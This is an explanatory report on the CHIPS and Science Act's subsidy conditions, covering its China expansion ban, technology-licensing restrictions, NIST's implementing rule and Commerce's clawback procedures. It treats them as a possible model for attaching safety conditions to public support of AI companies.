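# The CHIPS Act's national-security conditions and clawbacks as a model for public support of AI companies

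## What did the CHIPS Act offer companies, and what did it ask in return?

The CHIPS and Science Act, a United States law passed in August 2022, pays companies to make semiconductors in the country. Semiconductors, or chips, store and process data in almost every electronic device. The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). *Semiconductors* (2025), from Congress's audit arm, the Government Accountability Office, reports that by 2022 Asian factories made and packaged about three quarters of all chips, and no American factory made the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI systems need, at commercial scale. A shortage from 2020 to 2023 hurt carmakers and medical equipment makers, among others,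 and some members of Congress wanted a domestic source of chips for weapons.

In return for the money, a company with a signed award, a "recipient", has to build what it promised. For ten years, it also may not materially expand its chipmaking in China or any other "country of concern", a group that includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. If it does, the Secretary of Commerce must take back the whole award, unless the two sides have agreed on measures that reduce the risk to national security.

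That ten-year ban is why the CHIPS Act interests people who work on AI policy. An ordinary building grant requires the builder to finish the building, but the CHIPS Act also restricts what a company and its corporate affiliates do in plants that the public money didn't fund. A government that subsidised an AI lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) would probably pay for something like a data centre, but the dangers from the lab depend mostly on which models it trains, how it tests them and whom it lets use them. If a chipmaker will accept limits on its business in China in return for money to build a factory in Texas, a subsidised lab might accept safety duties on similar terms.

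### The money and the office that runs it

Congress set up the programme in two steps. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 allowed Commerce to give financial help to chip projects but supplied no money. The 2022 law added the ban on expansion and provided $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research and development, in yearly instalments that ended with fiscal year 2026. Some accounts, such as a letter from Senator Baldwin's office, give a total of about $52 billion because they include three smaller funds for defence, workforce training and international cooperation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) lists. A separate part of the law offers companies a tax credit on chip factories, originally 25 percent of the capital cost and now 35 percent.

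The clawbacks relevant to AI policymakers apply to the $39 billion, not the research money. Commerce may use up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to back loans and loan guarantees, and a 2024 appropriations law set aside another $3.5 billion for a defence programme called Secure Enclave. Nearly all the rest is direct funding, which a company keeps if it meets the terms.

The CHIPS Program Office, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the manufacturing awards. In March 2025 President Trump created a US Investment Accelerator in Commerce to oversee the office, with instructions to negotiate better deals than the previous administration had.

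By 15 July 2026 Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), the follow-up to the 2025 report. (The 2026 report's summary gives $31.5 billion, and its figure for the end of April 2026 is $31.2 billion.) As of July 2025, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Intel, Micron and Samsung held 84 percent of all grants and loans. The conditions on CHIPS money therefore fall mainly on these four companies, all of which have lawyers who can negotiate the terms.

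### From application to payment

An award starts with a public notice that describes what Commerce will fund and how it will choose recipients. Commerce published the main notice in February 2023. Companies based abroad could apply if the factory was in the United States, and TSMC and Samsung did. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition relating to foreign entities of concern* bars funding for any foreign entity that is on certain US government lists or under the authority of a listed country's government.

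Commerce then signed a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms with the applicants it thought likely to succeed. Officials reviewed each company's finances, customers, suppliers and foreign ties and negotiated with it before signing the award agreement, the contract that sets payments, conditions and remedies. The process was slow. Commerce signed its first preliminary memorandum in December 2023, sixteen months after the law passed, and announced its first final award in September 2024. Twelve companies with preliminary terms still had no final award in June 2026, as far as the Congressional Research Service could tell from public records.

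After signing an agreement, a company must first pay for the work itself, reach a milestone (a defined step, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production), and send in proof. Commerce checks the proof and then, in effect, reimburses part of the cost. GAO found that awards for the first 40 projects covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of expected capital spending, with a median of 14.2 percent. Those projects had 161 milestones, running from November 2024 to October 2033. In June 2025, Commerce certified the first project as complete, a factory in Phoenix with an award of $2.9 billion. Its owner had begun building it before the Act passed.

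### Clawing back and withholding

A clawback is a right to recover money already paid when the recipient breaks a condition. Withholding means keeping back money not yet paid. The award agreements contain both, and GAO separates them by date:

- The *anticipated completion date* is when the company expects to reach a milestone. Missing it costs nothing.
- The *due date* is the last day on which reaching the milestone still earns the payment attached to it. A company that misses it loses that payment.
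- The *clawback date* applies to the project as a whole. If the company has not finished by then, Commerce may demand the return of what it has already paid.

Suppose a company expects to install its equipment in 2027, with a due date in 2028 and a clawback date for the factory in 2031. If it installs the equipment in early 2028, it is behind schedule but can still receive the payment for that step. If it installs the equipment in 2029, it forfeits that payment. If the factory is still unfinished in 2032, the government could also claw back the payments for the earlier steps.

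Withholding money is much easier for Commerce than clawing it back. It can hold back the payment, and the company, which has already spent its own money, has a strong reason to comply quickly. To claw money back, Commerce must collect it from a company that may dispute the breach or be short of funds. By the end of April 2026, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had awarded, so it could still withhold about $18 billion but could recover the rest only through a clawback. Intel had received $7.9 billion of the money paid, under a contract that Commerce had rewritten in August 2025.

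Once a company has proved that it met its last milestone, Commerce has no more money to withhold. But the ban on expansion in China runs for ten years from the award, which for an agreement signed in late 2024 means until late 2034. In the final years, Commerce can enforce the ban only through the threat of repayment.

### Statute, regulation and contract

The conditions on a CHIPS award sit in three different places, and the place decides who can remove them.

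| Where the condition sits | Examples | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Ten-year ban on expansion in countries of concern; no CHIPS money for share buybacks or dividends | Congress | A new law |
| Regulation | Growth above 5 percent counts as expansion; a 25 percent stake counts as foreign-government control | Commerce, through NIST | A published rule |
| Contract only | Profit sharing; childcare plans; construction dates | Commerce and the company together | A signed amendment |

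The ban on expansion is in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section, and the ban on spending the money on buybacks or dividends is in section 102(g) of the 2022 law. Both are statutory, so no Secretary of Commerce can negotiate them away. Congress has amended the Act twice since 2022, once to exempt some projects from environmental review and once to raise the tax credit, but has not changed the clawbacks.

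The statute fixes the ban's length, its reach over affiliates and the penalty, but it leaves other terms open. It forbids any "significant transaction" that involves a "material expansion" of capacity, yet it leaves the definition of the first phrase to the award agreement and does not specify how much growth is material. Much of a statutory condition's meaning therefore comes from the other two layers.

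A NIST rule of September 2023 set the threshold for material expansion. As NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, an existing factory expands materially when its capacity grows by more than 5 percent over the level recorded in the agreement. The rule also treats a company as controlled by the Chinese government, for example, when that government holds 25 percent of its votes, board seats or equity.

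American agencies usually have to publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments and answer them, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court to review it. Congress exempted the Secretary's work on the expansion ban from the general statute that imposes both requirements, but did not extend the exemption to the Act's other main security condition, which limits joint research and technology licensing with foreign entities of concern. The regulations can change quickly. NIST's original definition mentioned only the growth of "an existing facility", which suggested that a recipient could build a new factory in China without breaking the ban. Three months after the rule came out, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) added new factories to the definition with effect from the day of publication, and NIST took no further comments. NIST argued that it was correcting an oversight,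 that the public had already commented on the original draft, and that rules about grants and contracts do not need the usual procedure anyway.

NIST's change was plainly right in substance, since it would have been absurd to ban companies from enlarging old factories but let them build new ones. But a Secretary could try the same shortcut to loosen the restriction, for example by raising the threshold from 5 percent to 15, and a critic would have trouble getting a court to review the change. The episode also did not test whether a new definition binds a company that has already signed, because no company had a final award in December 2023.

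The award contracts rest on a short clause of the U.S. Code that lets the Secretary of Commerce make agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". Commerce used this freedom to obtain profit sharing, which it calls "upside sharing" and which the Act does not require, on 27 of the first 40 projects. If a project's profits pass an agreed threshold, the company hands over part of the excess, with a median share of 22 percent. Commerce did not expect to collect much. Applicants have a motive to understate their future profits to win a larger grant, and profit sharing makes understatement expensive.

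Commerce similarly based its childcare requirement on the statute's call for commitments to "worker and community investment", though the statute does not mention childcare. The department told companies seeking more than $150 million to submit plans for the care of their workers' children, as Fox Business' *Biden admin tells companies seeking CHIPS funding to avoid stock buybacks* reported.

Both the CHIPS Act and individual awards can restrict share buybacks. The statutory ban covers only the CHIPS money itself, so a company can spend the grant on a factory and use the cash it saved to buy back its own shares. Commerce tried to narrow that gap. NIST's *CHIPS for America Fact Sheet* told applicants to state their buyback plans for the next five years and promised to favour those that held back. But any limit on how a company uses its own cash is a term of its individual award, which NIST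 settled case by case.

The CHIPS Act requires the Secretary of Commerce to set start and completion dates for every project, and to progressively recover up to the full award from a company that misses them. The Secretary can waive recovery only for causes the company could not foresee or control, and must notify Congress. But the dates appear only in the contract, and the waiver clause deals with delayed projects. It does not mention deadlines that both sides agree to move before they arrive. One recipient has already postponed the completion and clawback dates for two projects by two years in this way, while adding a third project elsewhere.

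A contract term gives the company some protection, since Commerce cannot tighten it without the company's signature. But Commerce and the company can agree to loosen it without a vote or a published rule. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Commerce amended its agreements with 14 recipients, dropping terms that included childcare requirements and the profit sharing on two projects.

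## What may a recipient not do in China and other countries of concern?

A company that takes CHIPS money accepts two main restrictions on its dealings with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For ten years, the Expansion Clawback limits how much chipmaking capacity it may add there. The Technology Clawback bars it from doing joint research on sensitive chip technology with a "foreign entity of concern", and from licensing such technology to one. That category includes nearly every company based in those four countries.

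The statute describes each restriction briefly, and most of the thresholds come from the NIST rule of September 2023. NIST received 27 comments on its March draft from chipmakers, trade associations, a union and a foreign government, among others. Its published replies show which requested changes it accepted and which it rejected. NIST expected the rule to affect fewer than ten companies, all with chip plants in countries of concern and headquarters elsewhere.

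### Which companies does the expansion ban cover, and for how long?

The grant's ten-year ban on expansion starts on the date of the award, whether or not the American factory is finished. A company that also claims the tax credit for chip factories accepts a similar ban, which runs for ten years from the day the subsidised property enters service. If a company received an award in 2024 and opened its factory in 2028, the grant's ban would end in 2034 and the tax credit's in 2038. When one commenter asked for a single period, NIST replied that Congress had fixed the grant's ten years in the Act. *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), shows that the grant's ban and its exceptions were unchanged in June 2026.

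The ban also covers the recipient's "affiliated group", a term from tax law that generally means companies linked by at least 80 percent ownership. Tax law normally excludes foreign corporations from such a group, but the CHIPS Act includes them. Companies often own Chinese plants through foreign subsidiaries, so the ban would otherwise miss many of the plants it is meant to cover.

NIST's draft set the ownership threshold for a recipient's affiliated group at 50 percent. NIST raised it to 80 percent in the final rule after commenters pointed out that the statute uses that figure. Suppose a recipient owns 60 percent of a joint venture that runs a chip plant in China, and a local partner owns the rest. The draft would have counted an expansion by the venture against the recipient, but the final rule does not, because the venture falls outside the affiliated group.

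NIST kept two ways to restrict such a venture. First, a deal between the recipient and the venture is still the recipient's own transaction, so paying for the new building would be risky. Second, the government can sometimes treat one company's act as another's under general legal principles, such as the law of agency. A careful lawyer would tell the recipient not to finance or direct the expansion.

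The ban covers only chip manufacturing, which NIST defines as producing wafers (the thin discs, usually of silicon, on which factories make many chips at once), fabricating chips on them, and packaging the finished chips. The definition excludes chipmaking equipment, polysilicon and other raw materials. NIST's published guidance confirms that a company that wins a CHIPS award to build chipmaking machines in the United States can also open a machine factory in China.

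An amendment text published by Senator Cotton's office would have imposed a harsher ban, covering research and development too and barring any "transaction" that involved "the expansion" of capacity. The enacted law includes the qualifiers "significant" and "material", which left NIST and the recipients' lawyers much room to argue over what the ban covers.

### How much may a plant grow?

Building a new chip plant of any size counts as a material expansion. At an existing plant, the limit of 5 percent over recorded capacity applies only to growth from an added cleanroom (the sealed, filtered space where chips are made), production line or other physical space. The 5 percent is a total for all ten years, so a company can't add 4 percent in one year and another 4 percent later.

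If a plant in China makes advanced chips and has a recorded capacity of 1,200,000 wafers a year, its owner may build enough new space to raise capacity by 5 percent, or 60,000 wafers, to 1,260,000 a year. Building space for any more than that is a material expansion.

A plant that makes older chips, which the Act calls "legacy" semiconductors, can expand by about twice as much. It keeps its exemption until it undergoes "significant renovations", which the eCFR's *Significant renovations* defines as added space that raises capacity by 10 percent or more. A plant with capacity for 1,200,000 wafers a year may therefore add up to 119,999. NIST's guidance says legacy plants may grow "by ten percent", which would allow the full 120,000. But the guidance also says the rule prevails if the two conflict, so a lawyer would advise staying below 120,000.

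If the owner replaces old machines with faster ones in the same cleanroom, capacity might rise by 150,000 wafers a year, or 12.5 percent. This would not breach the rule for either kind of plant, because the definition counts only growth from added space. As the rule is worded, the gain also appears to leave the allowance untouched, so the owner of an advanced plant could add another 60,000 wafers a year with a new cleanroom.

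| Change over the ten years | If the plant makes advanced chips | If the plant makes legacy chips |
|---|---|---|
| New space adds 60,000 wafers a year | Allowed | Allowed |
| New space adds 100,000 | Breach | Allowed |
| New space adds 120,000 | Breach | Breach, unless the host market uses 85 percent of the plant's output |
| Better machines in the same space add 150,000 | Allowed | Allowed |
| The company builds a separate new plant | Breach | Breach, unless the host market uses 85 percent of the new plant's output |

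The recorded capacity can matter more than the percentage. Chipmakers told NIST that plants seldom run at their full design capacity, because demand fluctuates and new lines take time to reach full output. For a finished plant, the agreement records a figure based on Commerce's assessment of past capacity. For a plant that its owner is still equipping, expanding or modernising, the Secretary may instead record the planned capacity or any lower figure.

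Suppose the advanced plant in the example was partway through an expansion to 1,500,000 wafers when its owner signed the agreement. If the agreement records 1,500,000, the owner can finish the work and then add another 75,000, putting the plant 31 percent above its starting point. If the agreement records 1,200,000, new space may take the plant only to 1,260,000. A recipient with half-built plants in China should therefore negotiate hardest over this number, and must do so before signing.

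The contract also defines which deals count as a "significant transaction". NIST's draft set the threshold at $100,000, added up over the whole term of the agreement. Commenters called that far too low for an industry with such high capital costs. NIST dropped the figure and accepted that different companies might need different thresholds, so two recipients with identical plants can face different limits. Even a generous threshold would probably exempt only small projects, since few expansions that add more than 5 percent to a chip plant cost little.

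### Why does NIST count floor space?

The draft rule would have treated the better machines in the example as a breach. According to NIST's later account, it defined material expansion as the addition of "physical space or equipment" that raised a plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. Chipmakers objected that they have to replace machines constantly to stay competitive. In its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's American trade body, argued that Congress had meant such ordinary business to continue. Some commenters proposed counting only cleanroom space added after the date of the award.

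NIST accepted most of this and removed equipment from the definition, partly for practical reasons. A plant's output varies with demand and routine upgrades, but its cleanroom space stays the same until someone builds more. NIST also found added space "substantially easier to monitor", which would help prevent evasion.

The change was a concession, but it also made the ban easier to enforce. Under the draft, Commerce would have had to work out how many wafers a new machine added, and the owner would have held most of the evidence. Under the final rule, an investigation can start by checking whether a building has gone up. Commerce still has to estimate capacity when an existing plant grows, but for a new plant it only has to show that construction took place. A similar rule for AI labs would need a measure as easy to check as floor space.

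A limit on space doesn't prevent every kind of growth. The ban measures the number of wafers, regardless of how advanced the chips on them are, so the Expansion Clawback doesn't stop an owner from buying newer machines and making more advanced chips on the same number of wafers. Export controls, a separate body of law, may stop the owner from buying those machines.

The wording also leaves some doubts that a recipient's lawyer would want to settle in the agreement:

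- The definition lists a "production line" beside cleanrooms and other space. If an owner fills an empty part of its cleanroom with a complete new line, that probably counts, though nobody has built anything. The rule doesn't explain where a set of new machines becomes a new line.
- The economic analysis published with the final rule, which repeats parts of the draft's, still describes upgrades as allowed "if overall production capacity is not increased". The binding definition contains no such condition. Commerce's description of the rule, which Export Compliance Daily (2023) quoted, also favours the looser reading, since it allows for both equipment upgrades and "efficiency improvements".

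Some commenters also asked NIST to raise the 5 percent limit, which they said would in practice freeze their plants for a decade. NIST refused, arguing that a higher limit would undermine the purpose of the Act and that 5 percent left enough room for ordinary upgrades. The point about upgrades fits the draft better than the final rule, in which ordinary upgrades no longer count toward the limit and the 5 percent is only an allowance for building. The change of measure was probably worth more to the industry than a few extra percentage points.

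The new wording also created the gap for new factories that NIST closed in December 2023. The draft had used the term "a facility", which NIST noted could mean an old or a new one. The industry had little reason to be surprised by the correction, because SIA had itself described the guardrails as a ban on building new plants, except for certain legacy ones.

### What is different about legacy chips?

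The statute defines logic chips, which do the processing in a computer, as legacy if they are of the "28 nanometer generation or older". The number labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer. The Secretary sets equivalent definitions for other products. For example, NIST counts flash memory as legacy when it has fewer than 128 layers, and packaging when it doesn't use advanced methods of stacking chips.

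Commenters asked NIST to widen the legacy category. Two wanted it to include every chip of the 28-nanometre generation that uses the older, flat kind of transistor. NIST refused, because a company could then keep improving its old process in China and still call it legacy. It also refused to include more advanced memory, but agreed to include some decades-old ways of stacking chips, which the draft had grouped with the advanced ones.

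The statute exempts existing legacy plants from the expansion ban without limiting their growth, and NIST added the 10 percent limit itself. Several commenters objected that the Act never uses the phrase "significant renovations" and that NIST was narrowing an exemption Congress had granted. NIST answered that, without a limit, a company could avoid the ban on new plants by building a huge extension to an old one. Both arguments have merit, but a company that disagrees with the limit has little chance to challenge it in court, because Congress exempted the Secretary's work on this ban from ordinary court review.

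Commerce can also allow a larger extension of a legacy plant by writing it into the company's agreement, because a plant loses its exemption only through renovations "not memorialized in the required agreement". When commenters asked for case-by-case waivers for legacy plants, NIST replied that agreements can be amended by mutual consent. In its guidance, NIST promises no exemptions or special licences, but such an amendment would have much the same effect for the company that obtained it. Amendments must be consistent with the statute and the rule, so Commerce couldn't use one to approve a new advanced plant.

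#### The 85 percent test

A company may also add legacy capacity, even a whole new plant, if the output "predominately serves the market" of a country of concern. NIST defines this as at least 85 percent of the plant's output, by value, ending up in final products used in that country. If a Chinese factory puts a chip into a washing machine and a family in Germany buys the machine, the chip counts as German consumption.

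The test applies to the output of the whole plant. Suppose the 1,200,000-wafer plant makes legacy chips and half of them end up outside China. Its owner adds capacity for 120,000 more wafers, all for Chinese use. If every wafer is worth the same, the Chinese share rises only from 50 to about 55 percent, so the expansion is a breach.

Chipmakers fought this test on two grounds:

- *The number.* They argued that "predominately" means more than half, or 70 percent at most, and cited agencies that had read it as 50 percent. NIST replied that Congress had used 85 percent to define a similar phrase in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. It feared that a lower figure would let American money indirectly support a surplus of cheap Chinese chips, which could drive other producers out and leave the US military dependent on China. One supporter of the 85 percent called it "somewhat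 arbitrary" but thought the idea sound, and compared the danger to China's steel exports.
- *The evidence.* Chipmakers sell to device makers and distributors, who sell on to others, so they often don't know where their chips end up. They asked to count the country to which they first ship the chips, or at least to have protection if they misjudged the share in good faith. NIST refused both requests. It accepted that companies might need new ways to track their products and believed they could develop them.

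NIST had just dropped equipment from the definition of expansion, partly because space was easier to monitor, yet here it chose a test that the companies say they can't carry out. The difference is easier to defend because the 85 percent test matters only to a company that wants an exception, and that company has to document where its chips go. A company that can't do this can choose not to build the plant.

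#### The two-year review

The Act requires the Secretary to revisit the definition of a legacy chip at least every two years, because chips that are advanced today will be old before the bans expire. The first review was due by August 2024, and the reviews continue until eight years after the last award. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, consider the state of the art at home and abroad, and aim for consistency with export controls.

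This review can only loosen the ban, because the U.S. Code provides for a notice that names "additional" legacy technologies. To tighten the ban, the Secretary must use a separate power to declare a type of chip critical to national security, which removes it from the legacy category regardless of its age. A search found no notice issued under the two-year duty, but this may not be a lapse, because the Secretary must issue one only "if applicable and necessary".

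### Joint research and licensing

A company could obey the expansion ban and still teach a Chinese rival how to make better chips. To address this risk, the Technology Clawback requires the Secretary to recover the whole award if a recipient knowingly does joint research with a foreign entity of concern, or licenses technology to one, and the research or license relates to technology that raises national-security concerns.

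NIST's draft applied this ban for ten years, to match the ban on expansion. Commenters doubted that NIST had the authority to do this, because the statute refers only to "the applicable term" of the award. NIST dropped the ten-year period and let each award agreement set its own, which may be shorter or longer.

#### Who counts as a foreign entity of concern?

The category includes people and companies on certain American sanctions and export-control lists. It also includes any organisation that has its principal place of business in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or was set up under one of those countries' laws. A private Chinese company counts even if the Chinese state owns none of it.

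The 25 percent ownership test also covers companies based elsewhere, and it counts private owners in the four countries as well as the governments. After a commenter warned about evasion, NIST specified that the holdings of several owners add up, so three Chinese investors with 10 percent each together meet the test. Individuals count as foreign entities of concern only while they are in one of the four countries. An Iranian working in Russia counts, but a Chinese engineer working lawfully in California or South Korea doesn't.

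Some companies wanted a fixed list of names to check. NIST refused and told them to investigate their partners. The word "knowingly" gives them limited protection, because NIST's definition includes companies that deliberately avoid finding out. Recipients also have to check their suppliers, since NIST's guidance forbids them to spend CHIPS money on goods or services from a foreign entity of concern.

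#### Which technologies are sensitive?

NIST's list has three parts:

- Chips that NIST calls critical to national security. Among them are chips hardened against radiation, chips for quantum computers, chips that work in extreme cold, chips that use light to carry data, and compound semiconductors, which are made of more than one element and which many advanced weapons need.
- Electronics that the United States already subjects to export controls for reasons of national security or regional stability.
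- Anything else that the Secretary decides to add.

Industry complained that the first group includes ordinary commercial products, such as chips made of silicon carbide. NIST kept them on the list, with a small exception for packaging one type of older chip. It wrote that recipients of public money should not add to the risk even where export controls would allow the work, so having an export licence is not enough.

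These chips also lose the favourable treatment for legacy products. A silicon carbide plant in China may expand by only 5 percent, even if it uses an old process, and it doesn't qualify for the 85 percent exception.

#### What remains allowed?

A safe harbour lets a company continue, without penalty, work that was already under way when the Secretary announced the list. The relevant date is 25 September 2023, when NIST published the rule. One commenter feared that companies would rush into new deals and claim they had planned them earlier. NIST responded by protecting only the projects recorded in the award agreement. The Secretary can also refuse an award until the company ends a project. If a technology is added to the list later, work that predates the addition should also qualify, but an agreement signed years before may not mention that work, so the company would need to have the agreement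 amended.

The draft had few exceptions, and on this point NIST made its largest concessions. The final rule allows:

- work in international standards bodies, where a ban would have kept American companies out of meetings that Chinese companies attend;
- patent licences, because anyone can already read a patent (trade secrets and unpublished know-how remain covered);
- research and licensing within a corporate group;
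- technical exchanges that a company needs to have an outside firm package or test its existing products;
- joint work on the design or specification of a product that one side will buy from the other;
- repairs, warranty service and customer support.

NIST needed the exception for corporate groups because a subsidiary set up under Chinese law is a foreign entity of concern, even if a recipient owns it. Without the exception, a recipient couldn't have shared sensitive know-how with its own Chinese plants. But the exception covers any company that the recipient controls, with no 80 percent test. A joint venture in which a recipient holds 60 percent can therefore fall outside the expansion ban and still receive the recipient's trade secrets, provided the recipient controls it.

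NIST refused an exception for basic research and published information because two partners can start from public knowledge and still produce something new that the foreign partner would then have. It also refused to exempt work between equipment makers and their suppliers of chemicals and materials, because that might help a country of concern make advanced chips for its military. A chipmaker may give a Chinese customer the technical information the customer needs to design a chip that the chipmaker will produce. NIST did not extend that exception to joint research, so the two companies should limit their joint work to the product itself.

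#### What about the recipient's sister companies?

The statute applies the Expansion Clawback to a recipient's affiliates but the Technology Clawback only to the recipient. A corporation could exploit this by having one subsidiary take the award while another licenses the technology to a Chinese partner. NIST's draft rule extended the Technology Clawback to affiliates, and commenters objected that Congress had not done so.

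NIST conceded the point about the statute but used the contract to close most of the gap. The final rule requires each award agreement to set out measures against evasion by "related entities", meaning all companies that control the recipient, that it controls, or that share a parent with it. This covers more companies than the 80 percent test, because a company can control another with a much smaller stake. NIST relied on the Secretary's broad freedom to set contract terms.

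The penalties differ as a result. Commenters had asked for a way to settle breaches of the Technology Clawback, like the mitigation agreements that the Act allows for expansions. NIST replied that when the recipient itself breaks the ban, for example by licensing a sensitive process to a Chinese company, the statute requires the Secretary to take back the whole award. If a related company such as the recipient's parent does the same, the Secretary can accept a mitigation agreement or take back only part of the award, because that company's duties come from the contract.

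## How is a breach found, and how is the money recovered?

The Secretary of Commerce investigates a suspected breach of a CHIPS award, decides whether it happened and collects the money. The two national-security clawbacks follow different procedures. A company that plans to expand a chip plant in China has to tell Commerce first, and if Commerce objects, the company can drop the plan and keep its award. Under the Technology Clawback, recipients have no general duty to notify Commerce, and a recipient that breaches its terms can't avoid repayment by stopping.

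The U.S. Code sets the main steps for handling an expansion. NIST's September 2023 rule added more detailed deadlines and nearly all of the procedure for the Technology Clawback.

### What happens when a company plans to expand?

A recipient must notify Commerce if it or a member of its affiliated group is planning any significant transaction that may materially expand chipmaking in a country of concern. The duty applies even if the company believes an exception, such as the one for legacy chips, covers the project. The chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice. It names the parties and their owners, describes any other significant foreign involvement, such as foreign financing, and gives the plant's current and planned products and capacity. The federal law against false statements applies to everything in the notice.

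Commerce can reject a notice that is incomplete or misleading, ask for more information, or accept it and open a review. It can also open a review without a notice, on the strength of any information it has, including tips from outsiders. In either case it must consult the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The review then runs as follows:

1. Commerce has 90 days from accepting the notice, or from opening its own review, to give the company an initial finding in writing.
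2. If the finding goes against the company, it has 14 days to ask Commerce to reconsider and may send new evidence. If it doesn't ask, the finding becomes final.
3. If it does ask, Commerce has 60 days from receiving the request to make a final finding.
4. After a final finding of a breach, the company must stop. Within 45 days its chief executive or an equivalent officer has to certify, in a signed letter, that it has ended or abandoned the transaction.

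Suppose Commerce accepts a notice on 1 March 2027 and both sides use all the time they have. The initial finding arrives on 30 May, the company asks for reconsideration on 13 June, Commerce makes its final finding on 12 August, and the letter is due on 26 September. The process takes 209 days, or about seven months.

The review could easily take longer. When Commerce asks for more information, the clock stops until Commerce considers the answer sufficient. The clock also stops during a government shutdown, and NIST's guidance lets the two sides extend or suspend the deadlines by written agreement. Under the statute, the 90 days start when Commerce *receives* a notice, but under the rule they start when Commerce *accepts* it. One commenter asked for a 10-day limit on the completeness check, but NIST refused because the material might be too long to read in that time. These delays mostly hurt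 the company, since starting to build before getting an answer would be rash.

NIST was also lenient about evidence. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to request "tangible proof" that the company has stopped, but the rule requires only the signed letter. A letter is weak evidence about a building site in China, though a named executive risks prosecution if it is false, and Commerce can ask for the records behind it.

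Under NIST's rule as worded, a company that gives notice of a forbidden plan loses its award only if it fails to drop the plan. A company that has already carried out a forbidden transaction owes the full amount even if it then stops, unless Commerce agrees to a settlement. This gives companies a strong reason to report plans before carrying them out.

The incentive to report is weaker for borderline projects. The rule punishes the forbidden expansion and sets no separate repayment for failing to report. A company that doesn't report a project that turns out to be lawful therefore doesn't owe its award back under the rule, though its award agreement may contain some other remedy. The company is also the first to judge whether a project needs a notice. If its engineers calculate that an extension will raise capacity by 4 percent, it may decide that no notice is due, and Commerce may never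 see the calculation.

### Mitigation agreements

A company's one remaining way to go ahead with a forbidden expansion is a mitigation agreement with Commerce. Commerce can negotiate one if the Secretary, after consulting the same two officials, decides that certain measures would reduce the risk to national security. The rule treats this as an amendment to the award agreement and allows Commerce to waive all or part of the debt. If the company later breaks the mitigation agreement, Commerce may recover the full award.

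Neither the statute nor the rule lists acceptable measures. Commerce might, for example, allow an extension if the plant makes only older chips, or if the company closes an equal amount of capacity elsewhere in China. This freedom is useful because chip projects differ so much, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on who is Secretary and how hard the company bargains.

NIST's rule stretches the statute's mitigation clause, which Congress wrote for a company "planning" a transaction, to cover a company that "has undertaken" one. A practical argument for this is that once a plant exists, limits on its use may protect the United States better than repayment would. But a company that expects to negotiate after a transaction has less reason to give notice before it.

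The public might never hear of such a settlement. The Act bars Commerce from publishing information it takes from a company's records, except with the company's consent or when legal proceedings or a report to Congress require it. Commerce must still notify the relevant committees of Congress within 60 days of finding a violation, and explain how it reached the finding and what it plans to do. But if the two sides settle before the company has broken its agreement, there may be no violation to report. The absence of public clawbacks is therefore poor evidence that companies are obeying the ban.

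### How does the Technology Clawback differ?

NIST's rule gives Commerce more freedom when it investigates joint research or technology licensing, and gives the company fewer ways out.

| Step | Expansion Clawback | Technology Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the company | Required before the transaction | None required by the rule |
| Time to answer Commerce's questions | "Promptly" | Three business days, unless Commerce grants more |
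| Initial finding | Within 90 days, with pauses | No deadline |
| Request to reconsider | Within 14 days | Within 14 days |
| Final finding after a request | Within 60 days of the request | Within 45 days of the initial finding |
| Time to stop | 45 days | None |
| Settlement | Mitigation agreement | None for the recipient's own breach |
| Amount | Full award, unless Commerce waives it | Full award |

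It makes some sense to give the recipient no chance to stop, because a company can cancel a building but can't take back a manufacturing process that a Chinese partner has already learned. Yet the result is harsh in minor cases. A recipient that knowingly shares one sensitive technique in a small joint project owes as much as one that transfers a whole production process. A Secretary who thought the penalty excessive could not impose a lesser one under the rule, and might be tempted to make no finding at all.

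### How does Commerce collect the debt?

Commerce may suspend further payments as soon as it makes an initial finding of a breach. If the final finding leads to recovery, the full award becomes a debt to the US government. The award agreement or mitigation agreement sets the deadline for payment. If the company misses it, Commerce can begin collection or refer the matter to the Department of Justice.

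Unless the award agreement sets a stricter term, interest starts only on the date of the final notification. If a company received $1 billion in 2025 and Commerce made a final finding in 2033, the company would owe $1 billion, with no interest for the eight years it held the money. Even after a full clawback, it would have saved about $370 million compared with borrowing the same sum at 4 percent a year.

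The binding text of NIST's rule makes recovery of the full award mandatory for a breach of either the expansion ban or the Technology Clawback, unless Commerce waives it for an expansion. NIST used weaker wording in the preamble, which explains the rule but isn't binding. There it wrote that a breach of the expansion ban "may" lead to recovery of the full award, and that a breach of the Technology Clawback may lead to recovery of "up to the full amount". A company would be mistaken to expect a partial penalty for its own illegal licensing deal because of that wording. On its questions-and-answers page, NIST states that the full amount "will be recovered" for a technology breach, but says only that the consequences of an expansion breach "can include" full recovery.

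The policy of granting no exemptions, stated on the page, mostly affects companies that act before asking, since those that ask first can seek an amendment to their agreement.

A company that disputes a finding has few ways to challenge it. It can request reconsideration, but the request goes to the Secretary, who made the finding and is also the other party to the contract. If the finding concerns an expansion, the company can't make the usual appeal to a judge, because such findings are exempt from ordinary court review. If the company refused to pay and the Department of Justice sued, the company could presumably defend itself in court, but it is uncertain how closely a judge would re-examine a finding about national security.

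### What if the company doesn't finish its factory?

NIST's procedure covers only the two national-security clawbacks. For an unfinished project, the award agreement sets the procedure, and the government can reclaim money already paid only after the clawback date, the last of the three dates that GAO describes.

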